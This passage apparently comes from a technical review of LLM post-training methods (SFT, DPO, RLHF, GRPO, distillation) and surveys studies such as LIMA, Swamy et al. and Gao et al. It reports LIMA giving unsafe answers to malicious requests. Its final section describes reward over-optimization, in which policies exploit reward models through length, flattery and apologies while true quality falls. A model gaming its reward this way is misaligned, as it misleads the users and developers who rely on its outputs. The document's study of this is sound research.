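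LIMA's results against other chatbots are less decisive than they look. "Equal or better" includes ties, so crowd workers strictly preferred GPT-4 to LIMA 57 per cent of the time. LIMA's win over text-davinci-003 is hard to interpret for the same reason as ChatGPT's lead over its imitators, because the two models started from different base models. Zhou and colleagues did not train LIMA further on comparisons, so nobody knows how much that would have added. They acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. It responded unsafely to four of ten requests with malicious intent, and it suggested a drug to a user who wanted to quieten a neighbour's dog by tampering with its food.

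LIMA also relied on human judgments of quality. For the largest part of the data, Zhou and colleagues took the questions with the most votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept each one's top answer only if its score was at least 10. They picked stories by hand from the most popular posts on Reddit. They also chose which version of the model to keep by reading its responses, because perplexity on unseen text got worse as the responses got better. LIMA is good evidence that a developer can build a capable chatbot without a reward model or reinforcement learning, but votes and careful selection provided some of the information about quality that RLHF gets from comparisons.

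### How little a base model needs

If fine-tuning teaches only format, a good prompt might replace it. A 2024 method called URIAL gets a base model to follow instructions by prompting it with an explanation of the task and some worked examples. Its developers also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and, according to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), found that SFT mainly changed the probabilities of tokens that affect style.

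Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into something measurable. They asked how much information a developer must add to a model to reach a given score on a task:

complexity(task, score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help

The program can use the model, but its length in bits counts only what is added, such as a prompt, training examples or new parameters. Text in the program is compressed using the model's predictions, so words with a high predicted probability take up little space. No method can find the shortest program for certain, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on the shortest length.

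Some very short programs raised the base models' scores sharply. Without help, the three models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2 per cent. 545 bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the large model could already do most of the maths. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Prompts, including URIAL's, worked best among the shortest programs, and fine-tuning on a selection of examples did better when the programs could be longer.

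Critics of the hypothesis found that models keep improving with more fine-tuning data, and that retraining only a model's output layer is not enough for maths problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and that the hypothesis should refer to reaching a chosen score instead of the best possible one. This defends the hypothesis partly by weakening it. They do not specify how short a program must be, or how high the score must be, for the adaptation to count as superficial, so it is hard to say what result would refute their version.

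Their own figures show that later training adds more than LIMA's hypothesis implies. They could get the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, to score at most 58.4 per cent on school maths, which took about 6 gigabytes of added information. The version with its developers' full later training scored 82.8 per cent. On a test of following precise instructions, the best score rose from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent. Part of the gain may come from practice, because the developers included training data for both tests.

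None of these tasks is open-ended. The results show that a base model can need very little help to solve a maths problem or translate a sentence. But a program that improves an answer's format may not improve the judgment behind advice.

### Copying a teacher or learning from its opinions

The studies of LIMA and the ChatGPT imitators did not compare SFT and preference training on the same base model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, did so in 2024, with a language model in place of the human raters. They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT and several base models, and trained copies of each base model in different ways:

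- One copy went through SFT on GPT-4's responses to all of the prompts.
- Another went through SFT on GPT-3.5's responses to a tenth of the prompts, then DPO on the rest. For each of these prompts, GPT-4 chose between a response from GPT-3.5 and one from the model itself.

GPT-4 then compared each finished model with text-davinci-003 on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval.

For most base models, training on GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's responses raised the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT alone. The gain for Mistral 7B was 14.4 points with DPO but only 3.4 with PPO. Sharma and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a limited computing budget. But for every base model, SFT on GPT-4's responses did at least as well as SFT on GPT-3.5's responses followed by GPT-4's feedback. Adding GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-4's own responses helped little or not at all. The results were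 similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

This is surprising, because the test favoured feedback by using the same model to choose the preferred responses in training and to judge the final results. Earlier studies that reported large gains from AI feedback had often used demonstrations written by GPT-3.5 and feedback from GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the improvement in those cases came largely from bringing in GPT-4.

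They offer a simplified example to explain why imitation can improve a student more than feedback does. Suppose there are 100 possible responses, ranked from 1 (worst) to 100 (best). The teacher usually writes responses ranked near 80, and the student near 40. Feedback on the student's own attempts moves it up the ranking, but those attempts hardly ever include a response as good as the teacher's, so there is rarely one to reward. A student that copies the teacher goes straight to about 80. If the student sometimes wrote responses better than the teacher's, feedback could take it further than copying.

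The base model mattered here too, and it made far more difference than the choice of training data. After training on GPT-4's feedback, Mistral 7B won 71.1 per cent of comparisons and Llama 7B won 45.0 per cent. When each model trained on preferences about the other's responses instead, Mistral won 68.5 per cent and Llama won 47.6 per cent.

For Olmo 3, by contrast, DPO did better than further SFT on a strong model's responses. The results probably differ because of how far ahead the teacher was. GPT-4 wrote much better responses than a newly fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model could, whereas Olmo 3 had already learned from better demonstrations than the new ones. SFT can therefore match preference training as long as there is a clearly better model to copy.

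Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, because people may prefer detailed answers that they would not or could not write themselves. GPT-4 can easily write detailed answers. For a language model, a comparison can even take more computation than a demonstration, because the model has to read two responses before it chooses. The gap in quality between human demonstrations and human preferences can therefore be much larger than the gap between GPT-4's responses and its preferences.

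### Copying step-by-step reasoning

The imitation models of 2023 copied finished answers. Since 2025, developers have also trained models on reasoning traces, the long step-by-step working that some models write before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, without any reinforcement learning. It reported these scores on AIME 2024, a school maths competition:

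| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, trained with reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen 32B, trained with SFT on R1's output | 72.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% |

For a model of this size, copying worked much better than reinforcement learning. The copy scored within about 7 points of its teacher, which had roughly 20 times as many parameters.

Alpaca and Vicuna scored far below their teachers on tests of knowledge, but the success of the models trained to copy R1 fits the finding that imitation works when the data covers the task. Hundreds of thousands of worked solutions cover competition maths far better than a mixture of ChatGPT conversations covers any one task. R1's students were also stronger base models than LLaMA. Worked solutions include the intermediate steps, so a student can learn how to reach an answer, whereas Vicuna was trained mostly on finished answers.

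Olmo 3's Think models also began with SFT on reasoning traces that came largely from other developers' models. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the later training stages raised the average test score only a little but raised the win rate on general requests more.

Copies also still fall short on facts, as suggested by the lower accuracy of reasoning models trained only on a stronger model's output. A student can learn from a trace how to solve an equation and then solve others, but the trace can't supply the many unrelated facts that a much larger teacher learned in pretraining. In on-policy distillation, which some developers now use, the teacher assesses the student's own text, but this still requires a good teacher.

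As Gudibande and colleagues point out, a copy can be only about as capable as the model it imitates. Someone therefore has to build the best model another way, though not necessarily with human preferences. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 from a base model using automatic checks of its answers and no demonstrations, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. But no such check exists for advice or stories. The chatbots that others copied for general conversation, from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 and Claude, had all learned from judgments of their own output, made by people or by another AI model.

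## Which part of preference training does the work

Developers who add preference training to SFT usually change four things at once. They collect new human judgments, let the model learn from bad responses as well as good ones, train it on text it has written itself, and switch to reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's lead over its SFT version could have come from any of these changes. Researchers have since tried to separate their effects, mostly with language models or automatic checks in place of human raters, because these make it less expensive to test one change at a time.

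### A puzzle about reward models

Unlike DPO, RLHF trains a separate reward model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this step cannot add information about what people prefer. The reward model learns people's preferences only from the comparisons, and the responses that the policy samples during training come with no new human judgments. Yet in the studies they cite, methods that use a reward model and fresh samples did better than methods such as DPO that train only on the original comparisons.

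They also proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. Every policy implies a set of scores for responses, as the derivation of DPO showed. The conditions are that the reward model can express exactly the scores that policies can imply, and that every stage of training finds the best possible solution. DPO then finds the policy whose implied scores best explain people's choices. RLHF first finds the scores that best explain those choices, then the policy that implies them. In the 70/30 example, both produce a policy that writes good responses 94.5 per cent of the time.

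Another of their theorems concerns SPIN, a 2024 method that treats each demonstration as the preferred response and a sample from the model as the rejected one. In a simplified version of SPIN, the average update is the same as SFT's. Lowering the probability of the model's samples in proportion to how often it produces them has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. In this case, the model's own samples help only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

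### Looking for the missing ingredient

To find out why practice differs from the theory, Swamy and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons between Reddit summaries. They compared two kinds of training:

- Offline training used the human comparisons directly.
- In online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human comparisons ranked them. The policy then trained on pairs made of the best and worst summaries.

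The online and offline runs both used DPO, started from the same SFT model and took the same number of training steps. Online training gave a win rate about 10 to 12 points higher, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO, without any new human data. This improvement therefore does not require an algorithm such as PPO.

Several explanations for the advantage of online training fit the results poorly. Online and offline training had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, which counts against the idea that online training works better by keeping the policy closer to that model. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from extra samples making a good policy easier to find, even if they add no information. Online training also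 still improved the offline DPO model when Swamy and colleagues used summaries from a single SFT model instead of many different models, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on reward models making better use of varied data.

Others have proposed that reward models are more accurate on unfamiliar responses than the scores implied by a policy. The experiments supported this, but the reward models were also better at predicting choices between familiar kinds of summary. The reward models and policies had started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons, so it remained unclear why the reward models were easier to train.

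### Why a judge can be easier to learn than a writer

Swamy and colleagues argue that checking a response is often simpler than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. In their example of a maze, someone judging a route only has to see whether it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while someone finding the way from any starting point has to know the right turn at every junction.

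Writing has a similar difficulty because a language model chooses one token at a time. A reward model sees the finished response, while a policy must allow for every way the text could continue. In a version of the problem that balances reward against variety, the best policy gives each possible next token a probability in proportion to:

sum of exp(r(y)) over every response y that begins with the text so far and that token

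Suppose a risky opening word leads to ten possible responses, one of which scores 3 and the rest 0, while a safe opening word leads to ten responses that each score 1. The exponentiated scores sum to 29.1 for the risky word and 27.2 for the safe one, so the best policy chooses the risky word 52 per cent of the time. The policy has to get this probability right before it has written any of the responses, whereas a reward model only has to score each finished response. DPO calculates its implied scores from the policy's token probabilities, so it has to learn the harder task directly.

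If training tends to find simple reward models, the policy stage only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward model. There are far fewer of these than there are possible policies, so a limited number of comparisons is more useful for finding a good one. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that training searches every reward model in the set.

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which leaves little planning to do. Online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point. They then used a version of ROUGE as the standard of quality. To judge by ROUGE, a model has to know the reference summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. Online training did not improve the score, although there was still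 room to improve, since another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly.

These results support the explanation but could have other causes. A two-word summary leaves little room for any method to improve it, and a reward model that doesn't know the reference summaries will rank samples badly. All the experiments also concern one kind of short text. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear once there are enough comparisons to learn the policy directly, but the advantage stayed roughly constant at every amount of data they tried. They infer that summarization would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

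### Contrast with worse responses

Human judgments may not be necessary if developers already know which response in a pair is likely to be better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether a model can learn from such pairs even when neither response is as good as its own. They began with something easy to count, the number of bold headings in a response:

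| Training of Llama 3.2 3B | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, with 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, with 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards writing three headings. DPO taught it that more headings were better, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading. A contrast between two responses teaches the model which way to change but not how far. That helps when more of a quality is always better, but does harm otherwise.

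They then tried the idea on Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published their training data. Its 8-billion-parameter SFT version averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each of 271,000 prompts, Geng and colleagues took responses from two small models of the same family and treated the larger model's response as better:

| Preferred and rejected responses | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Tülu's average after DPO |
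|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | Much stronger models | 63.0 |

Tülu 3's data included responses from models with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's ratings of them cost about $10,000. Always preferring the larger model's response cost nothing and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings 80.5 per cent of the time. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to relabel their best pairs, the average score after training was 62.9, about the same as with the original labels.

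The pairs behind the best result were stronger than they appear. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 31.2 for the Tülu SFT model, so the student had a better model to learn from in maths. AlpacaEval 2.0 alone accounted for more than a third of the total gain across the 11 benchmarks. The Llama pairs are a cleaner example. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on a set of school maths problems, slightly below the Tülu model's 76.0, but training on the contrast between the paired responses raised Tülu to 81.5.

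SFT on the same kind of data worked only when the model that wrote the responses was stronger than Tülu. Even SFT on responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model helped less than DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's responses as the preferred ones. However, Tülu had already learned from strong demonstrations, which may have left little for SFT to improve. Olmo 3 was in the same situation when DPO did better than further SFT.

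Geng and colleagues use a linear classifier, a simpler kind of model, to explain how two poor teachers can improve a better student. Suppose the better teacher's parameters point towards the truth with a strength of 0.5 and the worse teacher's with a strength of 0.3. Training the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one leaves a push of 0.2 towards the truth. The teachers' mistakes also push the student, but in a model with many parameters this push is unlikely to line up with the student's existing mistakes. The student can improve for a while, but training for too long would teach it the teachers' mistakes.

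Contrast between the preferred and rejected responses does not always help. Across 21 datasets, larger differences in quality improved results until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then the benefit levelled off. Training made Tülu worse when the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Both responses in these pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and training made Tülu less likely to produce either. Geng and colleagues suspect that it learned to avoid good behaviour. A model much weaker than those that wrote its training responses may improve more by imitating them.

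### Rewards from automatic checkers

In maths and programming, a computer program can replace the reward model. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) describes the usual method, which rewards a model for a correct final answer to a maths problem or for code that passes its tests. The generation-verification gap can be very wide here, since comparing a number with an answer key is far easier than solving the problem. Developers do not have to train the program or collect human preferences for it.

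A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and 2 of 8 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

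Checkers also make it easier to see in experiments what difference the source of the text makes, because a researcher can use the same checker to select correct demonstrations for SFT and to reward a model's own answers.

### Training on the model's own text

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated on-policy data from contrast. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to answer chemistry questions in four ways:

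| Source of the training text | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written in advance by others | SFT | SimPO, a method similar to DPO |
| Sampled from the model during training | Reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers | GRPO |

They then measured how much of its other abilities the model had lost by the time it reached a given accuracy in chemistry. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, programming and following instructions. The two methods that used the model's own text caused much less forgetting than the two that used other text. Learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting.

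They attribute this to how far training moves the model. In a small experiment, they trained a network to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct response to an even one. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.4 to odd digits. Reinforcement learning scales up the probabilities of the two even answers proportionally, to 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "8", and the KL divergence from the starting network is 0.51. If SFT used "8" as the label for every even digit, the divergence would be 2.30. Both networks would be perfectly accurate, but the one trained with SFT would have changed much more.

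In this experiment, the KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting very well, whichever method the researchers used. The link was weaker but still clear across their language models. They also calculated which correct labels would change the network least, then used those labels for SFT. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage came from the training data rather than the algorithm.

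*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with larger models. It compared GRPO against SFT on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average loss on other tests, in percentage points. Negative losses are slight improvements.

| Model and task | Gain from SFT | Loss from SFT | Gain from GRPO | Loss from GRPO |
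|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, precise instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, precise instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

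Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases. A simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, usually gained less on the new task but also caused little forgetting. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting. But when the model wrote a new set of answers before each pass through the data, SFT was at least as accurate as ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting.

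It is surprising that reinforcement learning (RL) preserves old abilities better than SFT if one thinks of RL as minimizing reverse KL, which tolerates leaving out parts of the target distribution. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL forgot the old task sooner than SFT only when the model could represent just one cluster of responses and had to move it from the old task to the new one. When the model had a separate cluster for each task, RL moved the new cluster and left the old one almost untouched, while SFT took some probability away from the old one.

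One of Chen and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that the perfectly accurate target closest to the starting model is the model's own answers with the wrong ones removed. SFT on those answers should therefore cause little forgetting, yet it caused a lot when Chen and colleagues tried it. The learning rate may be part of the reason, since a lower one reduced forgetting but left the model short of the accuracy they wanted. They also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Both groups agree that on-policy data helps, but the reason is less certain.

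### Supervised learning on selected samples

If on-policy data matters more than the algorithm, SFT on a model's own best answers should do much of what reinforcement learning does. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simplified GRPO into such a method to shorten the working that reasoning models write before they answer. They gave correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens a reward of 1 and all others 0, then removed the KL penalty and the comparison with the group's average. In the example with 2 right answers out of 8, the weights of 1.73 and −0.58 become 1 and 0 if both right answers are short enough. The model then trains only on those two answers, as it would in SFT.

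They tested this on two models that had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek's R1. Across five maths tests, the smaller model's answers shrank from an average of 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy rose from 59.0 to 59.9 per cent. The larger model's answers became 70 per cent shorter, and its accuracy fell from 73.3 to 72.8 per cent. Training took about 30 per cent as long as it did with a reinforcement learning method that used a similar reward.

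The training depended on fresh samples. When the larger model wrote enough answers for 50 training steps at once, instead of new ones at each step, its answers became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially. Zhao and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason such methods work. Their aim was narrow, however, because the models could already solve the problems and only had to favour their shorter solutions.

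Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) had tried a similar method, SuperHF, with a reward model trained on human preferences. Their 7-billion-parameter model generated 16 responses to each prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest, much as early versions of Llama 2-Chat had been. They added a KL penalty, without which the model's responses became very similar. Starting from an SFT model, SuperHF reached higher reward scores than PPO. It was also easier to tune. Among 100 training runs with different settings, 37 per cent of the PPO runs became unstable, while none of the SuperHF runs did. Each SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run because it had to sample so many responses.

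Results were less clear in a separate test, in which GPT-4 compared responses from eight models. The best SuperHF model ranked first overall but lost head-to-head to a model trained only with SFT on the preferred responses from the human comparisons. The PPO models did poorly even after months of tuning, so the study is weak evidence against PPO when run by people with more experience with it. It does show that a reward model can be useful without reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

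On-policy distillation needs no reward model. The student model writes a response, a stronger teacher model computes the probability of each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student is therefore trained on prefixes it generated itself, as DAgger requires. If the student writes "My boss promoted me" about a person who was fired, the teacher can give "promoted" a low probability and better words higher ones. A reward for the whole response would not identify the faulty word.

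### Rewards without preference labels

Wang and colleagues kept reinforcement learning and on-policy data but removed the preference labels. In their method, RLSR, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and each is rewarded for similarity in meaning to a demonstration. A separate embedding model turns each text into a vector of numbers, and the reward depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A response that uses "sacked" where the demonstration has "fired" should lose little reward. But an embedding model may also rate "promoted" as quite similar to "fired", because the two words appear in similar contexts.

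They trained three base models on 100,000 demonstrations from a dataset called INFINITY. Their win rates on AlpacaEval, after a correction for length, were:

| Base model | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 37.1% | 35.9% | 45.3% |

RLSR alone beat SFT for only one of the three models. With a much larger embedding model, it also did better for Qwen 2.5 32B, at 42.2 per cent. On a second set of demonstrations, RLSR alone beat SFT for all three models. Using both RLSR and SFT always did better than SFT alone, which suggests that demonstrations contain information that the usual likelihood training does not fully use.

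RLSR uses more than the demonstrations, though, because every reward depends on embedding models that learned from other text which passages are similar in meaning. RLSR also takes more computation than SFT, and the comparison did not include SFT with a similar amount. The results show that some of the improvement usually credited to preference training is possible without preference labels. They do not show how much a reward model trained on human choices would have added.

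### Different measures of success

The studies seem to disagree about contrast, but they measured different things. Geng and colleagues found that contrast could raise a model's average benchmark scores when imitation lowered them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that learning from wrong answers made little difference to how much a model forgot on the way to a given accuracy. The good examples also differed in quality. Shenfeld and colleagues' models learned from correct answers, which are worth imitating, whereas some of the preferred responses in Geng and colleagues' pairs were worse than the student's own.

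The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the second set of demonstrations, once with RLSR and once with SFT. On AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, the RLSR model won 8.6 per cent of comparisons and the SFT model won 4.1 per cent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the RLSR model scored 20.6 and the SFT model scored 58.4.

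Similarly, Chen and colleagues' SFT models gained more than their GRPO models at following precise instructions, but lost more on other tasks. A developer may accept that loss in a specialized model, but probably not in a general chatbot. The studies also differ on how recent a model's own samples must be. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, generating new samples for each pass through the data was enough to prevent most forgetting, but Zhao and colleagues could not shorten answers safely with samples up to 50 steps old.

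All seven studies relied on language models or automatic tests, rather than people, for their main results. On-policy data has the most consistent support, but much of that support comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. The closest test of open-ended writing is Swamy and colleagues' experiment, in which the model's own samples helped only when a learned judge was good enough to rank them.

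### What the base model contributes

Training on a model's own answers can work only if some of those answers are good. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight has less than a 1 per cent chance of including a correct answer. When all eight answers are wrong, they get the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

Research from 2026 suggests that much of the finished model's ability was there from the start. Zhang, Lu and colleagues recovered most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in maths by changing only a few of a base model's tokens. Zhao and colleagues chose models that could already reason well, and simplified their method on the assumption that these models did not need to explore new kinds of solution.

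Results can also vary between models. In Chen and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, GRPO raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 60.4 points and that of Qwen 2.5 7B by 29.2. REINFORCE helped Qwen more, raising its score by 11.9 points and Llama's by 7.5. A comparison of algorithms on one model may therefore not hold for others.

SFT can supply abilities that a base model lacks. Llama 3.1 8B learned little about following precise instructions from RLSR alone, but SFT followed by RLSR brought its IFEval score to 62.7, higher than with SFT alone.

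## Where human preferences are a poor guide to quality

The case for preference training assumes that raters choose good responses, and that a reward model trained on a limited number of those choices can still distinguish good responses from bad ones when the policy generates new text. Researchers have found problems with both assumptions.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a developer can push a policy towards higher scores. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the SFT model, and labelers compared the results with the Reddit posters' own summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but more led to reward over-optimization, in which the summaries got worse although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually, the reward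 model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports the same pattern for general requests, again with human raters. PPO gave the best results after 40 to 80 training steps. Sampling several responses and keeping the one the reward model scored highest worked best with about 16 samples. Beyond these points, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the responses less.

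A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain why. Three possible responses have a true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The third also has an irrelevant feature that the reward model mistakes for quality, so their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose the starting model writes them 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the time. The reweighting rule for the best policy then gives:

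| β | Share of the third response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | Almost 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Light training replaces the second response with the first, which is a real improvement. Heavier training replaces the first with the third to raise the score by 0.02. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes an actual case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

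Human ratings are too expensive for measuring this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the original. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the original model's scores well:

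keeping the best of n samples: true reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

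Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty was no better than stopping early, because policies trained with and without it had the same true reward at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Collecting more comparisons brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by at most about 41 per cent. Results from their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the formula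 closely, but the experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

Inconsistent raters may be part of the cause. In *AlpacaFarm*, over-optimization disappeared when GPT-4 supplied very consistent preferences and returned when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Random mistakes cancel out only if there are enough comparisons, and this dataset covered just 10,000 instructions. But simple noise in the scores cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, true quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly. For quality to fall, some poor responses must get especially high scores, like the third response in the example.

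DPO drops the reward model but still overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Several remedies help to some extent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends using several reward models together, since disagreement between them can reveal an unreliable score. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization but helps less each time, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Another method, BSPO, discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In one test in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the learned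 score and the true reward, which also came from a model, both kept rising under BSPO but not under PPO. The simplest remedy is still to stop training in time, which requires people to judge the policy's output as training goes on.

### Preference for length

In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred longer responses 62 per cent of the time and responses with lists 69 per cent. The average response grew from 278 characters after SFT to 683 after 40 steps of PPO. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model answered that the German people did. The PPO model wrote a paragraph covering several centuries and wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. The researchers could not tell whether training had improved accuracy.

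Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They grouped responses from SFT and PPO models by length and compared the scores within each group. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. AlpacaFarm's simulated raters then compared both kinds of model with the SFT model:

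| Source of the comparisons | Gain in reward explained by length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general questions, judged by people | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Answers to technical questions, ranked by votes | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, with artificial preferences | 73% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on response length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated raters favoured long answers, but that does not fully explain the result. On the general questions, the longest of eight SFT responses was longer on average than a response from the model trained on length, yet it won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

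These figures make it risky to treat a higher win rate as proof that a model has learned what people value, but they probably overstate the problem for better-run projects. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers much more training and supervision, and length explained only about a third of the gap between their feedback-trained and supervised models.

Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences of the people who trained them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while keeping the rest similar. The preferences of four reward models differed from those of the majority of three human judges on 39.4 per cent of the resulting pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12), but a strong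 reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). This may be because people choose long responses mainly when the extra words are useful, while reward models learn to favour length itself.

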